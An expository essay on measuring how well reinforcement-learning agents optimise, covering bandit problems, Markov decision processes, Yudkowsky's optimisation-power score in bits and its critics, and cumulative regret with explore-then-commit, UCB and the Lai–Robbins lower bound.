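# Regret and Sample Complexity as Measures of an Agent's Ability to Optimise

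## Agents, environments and learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program that plays backgammon, the controller of a robot arm, or a gambler at a slot machine. Its environment is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, which measures how good the immediate result was. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, usually without knowing beforehand how the environment works.

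Theorists mostly evaluate such an agent by how much reward it loses while learning, how many poor decisions it makes, or how much experience it needs. One can also ignore the learning and evaluate only the result, either the outcome the agent brings about or the behaviour it ends up with. Both approaches use the same few concepts.

### The interaction loop

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), illustrates the loop with a short exchange. The agent starts in state 65 (a state is a description of the agent's situation), where it has four possible actions. It picks action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it picks action 1, receives a reward of −4 and returns to state 65. It picks action 2 again, but this time it receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44.

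The same action in the same state had two different results because environments of this kind can be random. A single trial of an action is therefore weak evidence about it. The agent also never finds out what action 1 would have led to in state 65. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, every training example comes with the right answer, whereas here the agent sees only the consequences of what it does. To learn about an untried action, it generally has to take it, even though the result may be bad.

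### Two slot machines

The simplest environment has a single state. This problem is called the multi-armed bandit because it is usually pictured as a row of slot machines, and "one-armed bandit" is slang for a slot machine. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the agent has a fixed number of pulls, and each machine pays 1 or 0 with a probability the agent does not know. Playing is free, so the agent loses out only when it uses a pull on an inferior machine.

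The running example is a player who has 1,000 pulls to divide between two slot machines. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise they pay nothing. The player does not know which is which. Each payoff is independent of the earlier ones, and the player sees only the payoff of the chosen machine.

A player who knew which machine was better would pull it every time. Without that knowledge, the player has to find out, and early results can mislead because the two probabilities are close. After one pull of each machine, the worse one is ahead one time in five, and the two are level half the time. More pulls of the machine that looks worse would show which is better, but those pulls may be wasted. This is the trade-off between exploration (acting to learn) and exploitation (acting on what one already believes). The right balance depends on the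 length of the game. With ten pulls, there is little time to use what one learns, while with 1,000, committing early to the wrong machine loses a lot of reward.

### Markov decision processes and value

In most problems an action also changes what the agent can do next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A bandit is an MDP with one state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

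*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of a machine with ten states of repair, from 10 (excellent) down to 1 (unable to function). Each use may worsen its condition but never improves it, and a repair resets it to 10. Suppose a machine in good condition earns more per use and a repair costs money. Then a repair loses money on the day and brings a gain only later, so an owner who looks only one step ahead would never pay for one.

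A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. "Repair at state 4 or below, otherwise keep using it" is a policy for the machine. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the total reward one can expect from following it from there, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

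where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from the start and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}$ is the average over runs that start in $s$ and follow $\pi$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Chen and colleagues call this quantity the effective horizon because it indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. Hardt and Recht say that discounting is mainly a mathematical convenience, though one can read $\gamma$ as an interest rate or as the chance of surviving another step.

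In other problems, the agent acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps, and the environment resets after each episode. Value is then the expected sum of the rewards remaining in the episode, and discounting is unnecessary. The reset is a strong assumption because it prevents the effects of a mistake from carrying over to the next episode. A third convention counts only the long-run average reward per step.

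The best policy can depend on which of these conventions is used. Kaelbling and colleagues construct an environment with three routes out of the starting state. The first soon gives a reward of 2 per step, the second gives 10 per step after a longer wait, and the third gives 11 per step, starting one step later than the second. Over five steps, the routes give total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average reward. Any claim that an agent optimises well therefore presupposes a choice of how to weight later rewards.

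Once that choice is fixed, in a finite MDP with discounting or episodes, at least one policy is best from every state at once. Someone who knows the probabilities and rewards can compute it without any trial and error. In the discounted case its value $V^{\star}$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^{\star}(s) = \max_{a}\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\star}(s') \right],$$

which equates the value of a state with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows. One can start from any guess at $V^{\star}$, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat; each round shrinks the largest error at least by the factor $\gamma$. A policy that comes out of this calculation and a policy that an agent reached after a million failures can be the same policy, with the same value.

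### Policies and learning algorithms

For the two slot machines, "always pull the left machine" is a policy, while "pull each machine 50 times, then stay with the one that has paid more" is a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm chooses actions from the whole history so far, so its behaviour changes with experience. This one is an explore-then-commit algorithm. After 100 pulls it settles on a policy, and which one depends partly on luck. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) define a policy as a map from the current state to probabilities over actions. They define a learning algorithm, which they call a learning rule, as a map from the history to a policy, which the agent then uses for its next action.

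A static score can evaluate a choice such as "always pull the left machine", but it ignores how the player learned to make that choice. If the left machine is better, a player who guessed this at the first pull gets the same score as one who worked it out over 100 pulls. Measures from learning theory evaluate the rule that produced the choice, so they depend on the pulls along the way, or at least on how many there were.

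Terminology varies across the field. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions. They note that this is a history-dependent policy, so they do not distinguish agents from policies. Their choice is reasonable. If a player keeps a tally of pulls and payoffs for each machine, and we treat the tally as the state, then a learning algorithm that uses only the tally is a fixed policy over tallies. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to compute the best such policy from the length of the game and a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible payoff rates before the first pull. If all rates are equally likely at the start, a machine with 3 payoffs in 4 pulls has a probability of 4/6 of paying next time, and the policy weighs such estimates against the value of learning more.

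So the line between a policy and a learning algorithm depends on what one counts as part of the state. In the slot-machine case, the natural choice is to count only what belongs to the machines. The machines have no memory, so their state never changes, and a systematic change in the player's choices in response to payoffs counts as learning.

The distinction between a fixed policy and a learning algorithm matters in practice for language models. As *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) sets out, a model with frozen weights can change its behaviour from one attempt to the next if its context, the text it reads before it responds, contains its earlier attempts and the rewards they earned. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) treats such a model as a learning algorithm. The model faces the same MDP for several episodes with the full transcript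 in its context, and the evaluation measures regret across those episodes. A model therefore counts as a learning algorithm if earlier experience of a task alters its later actions in that task, whether or not its weights change.

Whether to grade the finished policy or the learning algorithm depends partly on how people use the system. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the dominant practice as "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it and deploy it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was frozen when it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its losses during training used computing time but harmed no opponent, so a score for the finished policy covers most of what people cared about in the match. By contrast, the developers of Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, collect users' reactions to its suggestions and roll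 out an updated policy within about two hours. Every poor suggestion reaches a real programmer, and no version is final. Behdin and colleagues want far more systems to work like this, though they concede that learning could not improve a checkers program that already plays the solved game perfectly.

### Where the experience comes from

How much a mistake matters also depends on how the agent gets its data, and Chen and colleagues organise the theory around this. In online learning, the agent learns only by acting in the real environment, step by step, and every action counts towards its performance. With a simulator, also called a generative model, it can sample the outcome of any action in any state as often as it likes, without first having to reach that state. In offline learning, it has a fixed set of past data, often from someone else's behaviour, and cannot gather more.

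In the example of the two slot machines, online learning is the game as described, where each of the 1,000 pulls counts towards the winnings. A simulator would give the player free practice pulls before the game. A wasted practice pull uses up a sample but loses no money, so the natural measure is how many samples the player needs before choosing well. In offline learning, the player would make a single decision using a log of another gambler's pulls.

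Learning from a fixed log is difficult when the log contains little data on some options. Chen and colleagues give an example with two machines whose noisy payoffs average 1 and 0, and a log in which every pull but one is of the better machine. Choosing the machine with the higher average in the log picks the wrong one at least 7.5% of the time, however long the log is, because noise can make the worse machine's single recorded payoff higher than the better machine's average. An online learner would pull the worse machine again. An offline learner can't, so it has to lower its estimates for options with little data, and even a perfect method is limited by the data in the log. A poor offline result may therefore be due more to the data than to the learner.

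### Several incompatible measures

Value measures how good a policy is. In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues asked how to evaluate the learning process itself, and reported that researchers were using several incompatible measures.

The first item on their list was a guarantee that the agent's behaviour eventually converges to optimal behaviour. They found this reassuring but useless in practice, since it sets no limit on how long the agent takes. An agent that quickly reaches 99% of the best possible performance and stays there may well be preferable to one that is certain to reach 100% but learns slowly.

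Learning algorithms can also be compared by their speed of convergence, but they usually reach full optimality only in the limit, so the time they take to get there can't be measured. One can instead measure the time taken to reach near-optimal behaviour, or performance after a given period, but this requires choosing how near is near enough or how long the period should be. Neither measure accounts for rewards and penalties along the way. An algorithm that quickly reaches a good policy may incur large penalties while learning, and a slower one may collect more reward in total.

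They thought regret was a more appropriate measure, but cautioned that results about it were "quite hard to obtain". Regret is the reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the start, and it penalises mistakes wherever they occur in the run. Results are now much easier to obtain for small, well-behaved environments. For episodic MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Chen and colleagues present algorithms whose regret is close to the smallest that any algorithm could guarantee. Theorists have meanwhile added another measure, PAC-MDP sample complexity, which counts the agent's poor decisions.

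The choice between regret and sample complexity depends partly on how we think of learning, so better theorems alone cannot settle it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to the assumption that learning is a search for a solution and can stop once the agent has found it. This assumption encourages us to judge an agent by its final policy and disregard its losses while learning. If learning is continual adaptation, there may be no final policy to judge, only the losses along the way. The first view fits a Go program that has stopped learning, and the second fits a code assistant that is constantly updated.

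## Scores for outcomes and for finished policies

The obvious way to measure how strongly an agent optimises is to identify the agent's goal and then measure how much of it the agent achieved. This gives a static score, which leaves out the learning process.

### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the best-known score for outcomes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, from the agent's least preferred to its most preferred, and a way to measure how large a set of outcomes is. In simple cases one can just count. The score depends on the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. These fractions can be extremely small, so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm and expresses the result in bits:

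$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes, $x$ is the outcome reached, and $y \succeq x$ means $y$ is at least as good as $x$. With eight outcomes and no ties, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit means half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one reached.

Suppose a safe has 10,000 possible combinations, only one of which opens it, and an agent cares only about opening it. If the outcome is the combination left on the dial, only one outcome in 10,000 is as good as success, so opening the safe scores $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. The score is the same whether the agent succeeds on the first attempt or the last. An agent that rules out 9,999 combinations and then stops scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as a closed safe, even though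 the agent now knows the right combination.

The number can be interpreted in terms of hypothetical attempts. Someone who dialled at random, without keeping track of past attempts, would need 10,000 attempts on average. The formula doesn't include the agent's own attempts, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected to this. In a later discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a critic complained that exhaustive search, which tries everything, gets the maximum score.

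Armstrong replied that a time limit affects the score by changing the outcome. If someone will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search would take longer, it produces nothing and scores 0. Likewise, if an alarm ended the safe game after 100 attempts, a search in random order would fail 99 times in 100. The critic answered that the score is then undefined until somebody sets the limit, because ten minutes and ten years of search get different scores. Armstrong accepted that the score applies to a particular system with particular hardware, not to an algorithm in the abstract.

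One can go further than Armstrong and rank outcomes by how early the safe opens. A search in random order is equally likely to succeed at any attempt from 1 to 10,000, so it succeeds by attempt $n$ with probability $n/10{,}000$. Relative to this search, opening the safe at attempt $n$ scores $\log_2(10{,}000/n)$ bits. That is 13.3 bits for the first attempt, 6.6 for the hundredth, 1 for the five-thousandth and 0 for the last. This score penalises slow search, but only because the ranking favours early opening, and a lucky first guess still gets the maximum.

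### Which outcomes to count

The score depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. If "open" and "closed" are the only two outcomes, opening the safe scores 1 bit instead of 13.3. Adding a dial with ten positions that does nothing multiplies both the number of settings and the number that open the safe by ten, so the score stays at 13.3 bits. But if only the total number of settings grows, the score rises even when the task gets no harder. If the maker prints the combination on the door, a safe with a million combinations is no harder to open than one with 10,000, yet opening it scores 19.9 bits.

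Toby, a commenter, made this point in response to Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must match, so only the string of all ones and the string of all zeros qualify. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds good. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits but takes only a few lines of code. The second is much harder, yet it scores less because many more strings qualify.

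Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short solution without effort. He said it would be the harder task for a program that tried random strings and learned only whether each one passed. Another commenter objected that such a program faces a different problem, and that the uniform string would again be easier with graded feedback after each attempt. In a similar case from Armstrong's thread, subtraction and a notoriously hard logic problem can be set up so that random guessing is equally likely to solve either. A program that can do only the subtraction then scores as high as one that can solve the logic problem.

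In his reply, Yudkowsky defends the bits as a measure of how rare a result is under random selection. He gives up on using them to compare skill across tasks, since difficulty also depends on how the agent can search. When a commenter suggested that finding the highest peak among many hills should count for more than climbing a single hill, he answered that the measure isn't meant to describe what a space is like for a particular search method.

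### Scores that use utilities

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. In the slot machine example, "always pull the better machine" scores 1 bit because it is the better of two fixed policies. It would still score 1 bit if the worse machine paid with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, although the choice would then matter five times as much. Alex Altair pointed out more generally in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) that an agent's score stays the same even if the outcomes better than the one it reached are given much higher utilities.

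When results are uncertain, the ranking can even put the wrong action first. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores $\log_2(3/2) \approx 0.58$ bits. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but a higher average score of 0.79 bits.

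Fixing this requires a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a default distribution $p$, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does not intervene. Adding a constant to $u$ or multiplying it by a positive number leaves every choice the same, so the units of utility are arbitrary and a good score should not depend on them.

One proposal replaces the fraction of outcomes by a fraction of utility. It measures every utility from the worst outcome $w$ and asks how much of the default expectation comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

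$$\mathrm{OP}_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}$$

In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores $\log_2(7/4) \approx 0.81$ bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening raises that score to about 1.58 bits, which is what the simple ranking gives, even though an impossible outcome should not make that difference.

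A simpler score is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by some fixed difference in utility to remove the units. If an open safe is worth 1 and a closed one 0, and the default is one random guess, certain success gains 0.9999 and an even chance gains 0.4999. This score is sensible but hardly new, and a short theorem shows why it is difficult to do anything else. If a continuous score does not depend on the units, is zero when expected utility is unchanged, rises whenever expected utility rises, and treats a gamble as the average of its outcomes, then it is expected utility measured from the default, in some choice of unit.

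Dropping the averaging condition leaves more room. One can then ask how far the default distribution must change to reach an expected utility at least as high as the agent's:

$$\min_{q \,:\, \mathbb{E}_q[u] \,\ge\, \mathbb{E}_{a}[u]} \;\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{a}[u]$ is the expected utility of the agent's action, and the sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. An agent certain to open the safe scores 13.3 bits, as before, and one with an even chance of opening it scores about 5.6.

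The distributions that reach a given expected utility with the least change have the form $p(x)e^{k u(x)}$, rescaled to sum to 1, where a larger $k$ moves more probability to better outcomes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call this the Boltzmann optimiser. To study what happens when an AI optimises an imperfect version of human values, they define an optimiser more generally as a map that takes an optimising power $k$, a value function and an initial distribution, and returns a new distribution. At $k=0$ the distribution is unchanged. As $k$ grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit it reaches the highest value available.

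In this definition, $k$ is a setting, not a measurement. At $k=1$, the Boltzmann optimiser opens the safe with a probability of about 0.00027. Another of Cross and colleagues' examples puts all the probability on a best state whenever $k$ is above zero, so at $k=1$ it is certain to open the safe. So $k$ can rank the strengths of one optimiser, but it can't be used to compare different optimisers. The map also has no input for the agent's history or number of attempts.

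### The default distribution

All of these utility-based scores depend on what would have happened without the agent, which is often unclear. If the alternative is one random guess, opening the safe scores 13.3 bits. If the alternative is a locksmith who succeeds nine times in ten, the score is 0.15 bits. If the safe would otherwise have stayed shut, the default probability of success is zero and the score is infinite.

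Altair asked whether "in the absence of" an optimiser should mean that its matter is gone or that it is present but inactive. Neither is easy to specify for something like evolution. A commenter suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. This separates optimisation from physical power, so a paralysed person does not score lower merely because "raise an arm" is not among the available outputs. Altair objected that random output can be far worse than no output, since a car with random controls hits things while a car with no driver stays where it is. The commenter replied that steering blindly is exactly what driving with zero intelligence looks like.

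Neither baseline is wrong, but they measure different things, so a score in bits means little unless its default is stated. For example, a driver who never leaves the garage gets no credit when compared with the parked car, but gets credit for avoiding all the damage of blind steering when compared with the random controls.

### The value of a finished policy

Reinforcement learning has its own static score, the value of the policy the agent ends up with. To measure it, one stops the learning, runs the policy many times and averages the total reward. This score needs no default distribution, preserves the size of differences, and depends less on luck than a score for a single outcome. If each of the two slot machines is pulled ten times, the worse one pays more than the better one about one time in four. But the policies "always pull the better machine" and "always pull the worse machine"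 have values of 6 and 5 for ten pulls, regardless of how a particular run turns out.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky considered and rejected average utility as a measure of intelligence. The units of utility are arbitrary, so average utility cannot compare agents that want different things, and an observer may not know what an agent wants. These objections are much weaker in reinforcement learning, because the designer specifies the reward and can give all the agents the same one.

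*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the results of such tests offline returns, as opposed to online returns, which are the rewards an agent collects while it learns. Researchers often plot offline returns as a curve, measured at intervals during training. Each point indicates how well the policy would do if training stopped there and the policy were fixed. The curve can look much like one for online returns, but it doesn't show how the agent behaved during training.

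Scoring an agent by the best policy it finds is right for some purposes. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, give the example of an engineer who wants the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant. Mistakes in the simulator have no consequences, so the engineer can keep the best policy found at any time and discard the rest. The paper also plots the performance of an agent that improves and then deteriorates as it continues to learn. This agent does about as well as many leading algorithms when judged by its best saved policy, but it is a failure if it must go on learning in the real world.

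If an agent recommends an option when learning ends, its simple regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value of its final policy.

### Three agents that open the same safe

These scores don't measure how an agent came to know the safe's combination. Suppose three agents each get a reward of 1 for opening the safe. The first agent's builder stored the combination in its memory. The second agent tries the combinations in order, succeeds at attempt 6,000 and remembers the number. The third guesses at random, is right the first time and remembers the number too.

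| Agent | Attempts | Score of the outcome | Value of the final policy | If the owner had set another combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built with the answer | 1 | 13.3 bits | 1 | Fails |
| Learned the answer | 6,000 | 13.3 bits | 1 | Succeeds within 10,000 attempts |
| Guessed the answer | 1 | 13.3 bits | 1 | Succeeds one time in 10,000 |

The utility-based scores are also equal if they are applied to the open safe with the same default for all three agents. All three end with the same policy, "dial this number", so any score for that policy is the same for each of them. The agents differ in how many attempts they needed and in what they would have done with a different safe. The last column describes the learning algorithm, which is not part of the final policy.

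Yudkowsky also allows for scoring the plan instead of the result, which could remove the luck. Given a utility function, the score measures how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. It depends on whose knowledge is used to calculate the expected utility. An observer who knows the combination gives the guesser's plan 13.3 bits. On the guesser's own information, all 10,000 single guesses are equally good, so the plan scores 0. Using the agent's own information therefore separates the guesser from the other two, but it doesn't separate knowledge that an agent acquired from knowledge that its builder put there. Separating those requires looking at what the agent does in other environments, as Legg–Hutter intelligence does by averaging an agent's reward over many of them.

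The omission is deliberate, because Yudkowsky wanted a definition that separates what an intelligent system achieves from how it works inside, much as a definition of flight should not mention feathers. A commenter on the original post distinguished power, which one observes from its effects on the world, from effort, which depends on the search process that produced those effects. Power may be all that matters to someone who only wants the safe open, or who fears what an AI might do, but someone who has to use the agent on a new safe needs to know more than its power.

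### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, because he did not think optimisation power alone was intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he explains why a correction like this is necessary. Evolution has produced impressive designs, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, $10^{44}$ experiments. Human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would do vastly better.

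If attempts are the resource, the learner now scores 13.3/6,000, or about 0.002 bits per attempt, while the other two agents score 13.3. Dividing by attempts accounts for the learner's search, but it ranks the lucky guesser equal to the agent that knew the combination and thousands of times above the learner, the only one that could open another safe. It is also unclear whose resources count. Somebody had to find the combination before storing it in the first agent, and including the builder's search in that agent's total could erase its advantage. Yudkowsky noticed the same ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search again in every game.

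Dividing bits by the resources used also gives the same method different scores at different levels of difficulty. Random search needs about $2^b$ attempts to reach a result worth $b$ bits, so it achieves about 0.01 bits per attempt at 10 bits and about 0.00002 at 20 bits. The second ratio is some 500 times worse because bits grow with the logarithm of the difficulty, while attempts grow with the difficulty itself. Yudkowsky gives the reverse case, in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed.

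The economist Robin Hanson had instead proposed studying how a system's output changes with each of its inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this was much less naive, but conceded that "divide by total resources" was "handwaving". He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. When one agent uses less time and another less memory, there may be no fact about which is more efficient.

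This weaker version is the useful one for learning. With experience as the resource, we can compare agents' sample efficiency, which is how much experience each needs to reach a given level of performance on the same task. Luck can affect the result of a single run, so one has to compare the learning algorithms over many runs or require a bound that holds with high probability.

Even then, a count of attempts doesn't measure how much is lost on each one. The count may be enough for the safe, where every wrong combination is equally bad, but it isn't enough for the slot machines. A player who spends 50 exploratory pulls on the worse machine before settling on the better one gives up an expected 5 payoffs if the worse machine pays with probability 0.5, and 25 if it pays with probability 0.1.

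## Cumulative regret: the reward lost while learning

William R. Thompson began the study of bandit problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, he objected to the cruelty of a trial that keeps assigning treatments blindly while evidence builds up about which one works. Such a trial may still end by recommending the right drug, which would earn it a perfect static score, but cumulative regret counts the losses of the patients who received the worse drug along the way.

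### The definition

Cumulative regret is the benchmark policy's expected reward over a period minus the agent's, with the learning phase included. In a bandit, the benchmark policy always pulls the best machine. Let $\mu^\star$ be the best machine's average payoff and $\mu_i$ the average payoff of machine $i$. The gap $\Delta_i = \mu^\star - \mu_i$ is what one pull of machine $i$ costs. If $a_t$ is the machine the agent chooses at pull $t$, and $N_i(n)$ is the number of times it pulls machine $i$ in $n$ pulls, its regret is

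$$R_n = n\mu^\star - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{a_t}\right] = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_i(n)].$$

The last expression multiplies the expected number of pulls of each machine by the expected reward lost on each pull. A count of poor decisions leaves out how much reward each one loses. In *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, Ji and Li (2023) give this limitation as a reason for studying regret.

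The formula uses average payoffs because luck in the actual payoffs could hide the losses from poor choices. Over 1,000 pulls, for example, the total from a machine that pays with probability 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 15. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls this version pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a comparison with whichever machine paid most in a particular run.

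Dividing regret by $n$ gives the average loss per pull. Regret is sublinear, written $R_n = o(n)$, if this average tends to zero as $n$ grows. Someone who picks at random between machines paying 0.6 and 0.5 loses an average of 0.05 per pull, so their regret grows linearly, reaching 50 after 1,000 pulls and 50,000 after a million. If regret grew as $\sqrt{n}$ instead, it would be about 32 after 1,000 pulls and 1,000 after a million. The total would still grow without limit, but the average loss per pull would fall from 0.032 to 0.001 and continue towards zero.

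### Exploring first and committing later

Suppose the player with 1,000 pulls tries each machine 100 times and then stays with the one that paid more, tossing a coin if they tie. The player loses an expected $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ payoffs on the 100 trials of the worse machine.

After the trials, the better machine is ahead by 10 payoffs on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The player therefore commits to the worse machine about 7.7% of the time. That mistake reduces the expected payoff by 0.1 on each of the remaining 800 pulls, or 80 in total. This adds $0.077 \times 80 \approx 6$ to the expected loss, bringing the regret to about 16.

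The expected loss of 16 is an average over two outcomes. Measured by the average payoffs of the machines pulled, about 92% of players who play this way lose 10 and the other 8% lose 90. An expected value doesn't show this spread, which is one reason theorists also prove bounds that hold with high probability.

Changing the number of trials moves the loss from one phase to the other:

| Trials of each machine | Loss during trials | Chance of committing wrongly | Expected loss afterwards | Regret |
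|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 32 | 33 |
| 50 | 5 | 16% | 14 | 19 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.7% | 6 | 16 |
| 200 | 20 | 2.2% | 1 | 21 |

A hundred trials of each machine is close to the best choice here, but the player can't work that out without knowing the gap. If the machines paid 0.6 and 0.3, 100 trials of each would give a regret of 30, while 30 trials of each would reduce it to about 11.

The best number of trials also depends on the length of the game. With 100 trials of each machine, the chance of a permanent mistake stays at 7.7% however long the game lasts, so regret grows linearly, at about 0.0077 per pull, and reaches about 7,700 over a million pulls. To make regret sublinear, the player has to use a longer trial phase in longer games.

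Garivier, Lattimore and Kaufmann (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit strategies*, studied two machines whose payoffs have normally distributed noise. They proved that exploring and then committing to one machine is necessarily suboptimal, even if the player knows the gap between the machines' average payoffs and uses the data to decide when to stop exploring.

### Upper confidence bounds

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule never commits. Before each pull, it gives every machine an optimistic score, equal to the machine's average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and then it pulls the machine with the highest score. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse for payoffs between 0 and 1, the score at pull $t$ is

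$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the observed average of machine $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An untried machine has an infinite bonus, so the rule begins by trying each one.

The rule corrects both kinds of error. If a machine looks better than it is, the player pulls it again, and the new payoffs lower its average. If a good machine had an unlucky start, its bonus grows slowly while the player pulls other machines, until the player eventually tries it again. The player who commits after 200 pulls cannot correct either error.

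The proof that regret grows only logarithmically starts from a standard inequality. After $s$ pulls, the chance that a machine's true rate exceeds its observed average by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for overestimates. Setting $\varepsilon$ equal to the bonus turns the bound into $t^{-\alpha}$, so errors larger than the bonus get rarer as the game goes on.

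Now suppose neither machine's error is larger than its bonus. The better machine's score is then at least $\mu^\star$, while the worse machine's score is at most its true rate plus twice its bonus. The player can choose the worse machine only if twice its bonus is at least the gap $\Delta$. But each pull of that machine shrinks its bonus, and after about $2\alpha \ln n/\Delta^2$ pulls the bonus is too small. From then on, the player chooses the worse machine only when an error exceeds its bonus. For $\alpha > 2$, the expected number of such occasions stays below a constant however long the game lasts. Multiplying the number of pulls by their cost gives, for two machines,

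$$R_n \le \frac{2\alpha\ln n}{\Delta} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-2}.$$

With more machines, the bound adds up one such expression for each inferior machine.

The gap appears in the denominator because closely matched machines are hard to tell apart. When the gap is smaller, each mistake loses less reward, but the number of pulls needed to detect the difference grows as $1/\Delta^2$.

This bound is far too loose to predict the regret on the slot machines. With $\alpha = 3$ it allows a regret of about 420 after 1,000 pulls, but even a player who always pulls the worse machine loses only 100. A rough calculation that ignores chance variation gives a better estimate. With $\alpha = 2$, which a sharper proof permits, a player following the rule pulls the worse machine about 190 times in the first 1,000 pulls, 530 times in 10,000 and 1,300 times in a million, losing about 19, 53 and 130. A player who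 tries each machine 100 times and then commits to one loses about 16, 86 and 7,700, so committing is slightly better over 1,000 pulls but far worse over a million.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Could a cleverer rule beat logarithmic growth? The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule can if it has to learn reliably whatever the machines pay. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the result for any number of machines that pay 1 or 0. For two machines that pay with probabilities $p$ and $q$, where $q$ is the higher, it becomes

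$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{R_n}{\ln n} \ge \frac{q-p}{\mathrm{kl}(p,q)},$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,(\ln p-\ln q) + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\bigr].$$

The left-hand side of the first line is the lowest level that the ratio of regret to $\ln n$ keeps returning to in the long run. The function $\mathrm{kl}$ is the relative entropy, in natural logarithms, for a machine with two possible payoffs. It measures how much evidence a pull gives, on average, that the machine pays at rate $p$ instead of $q$.

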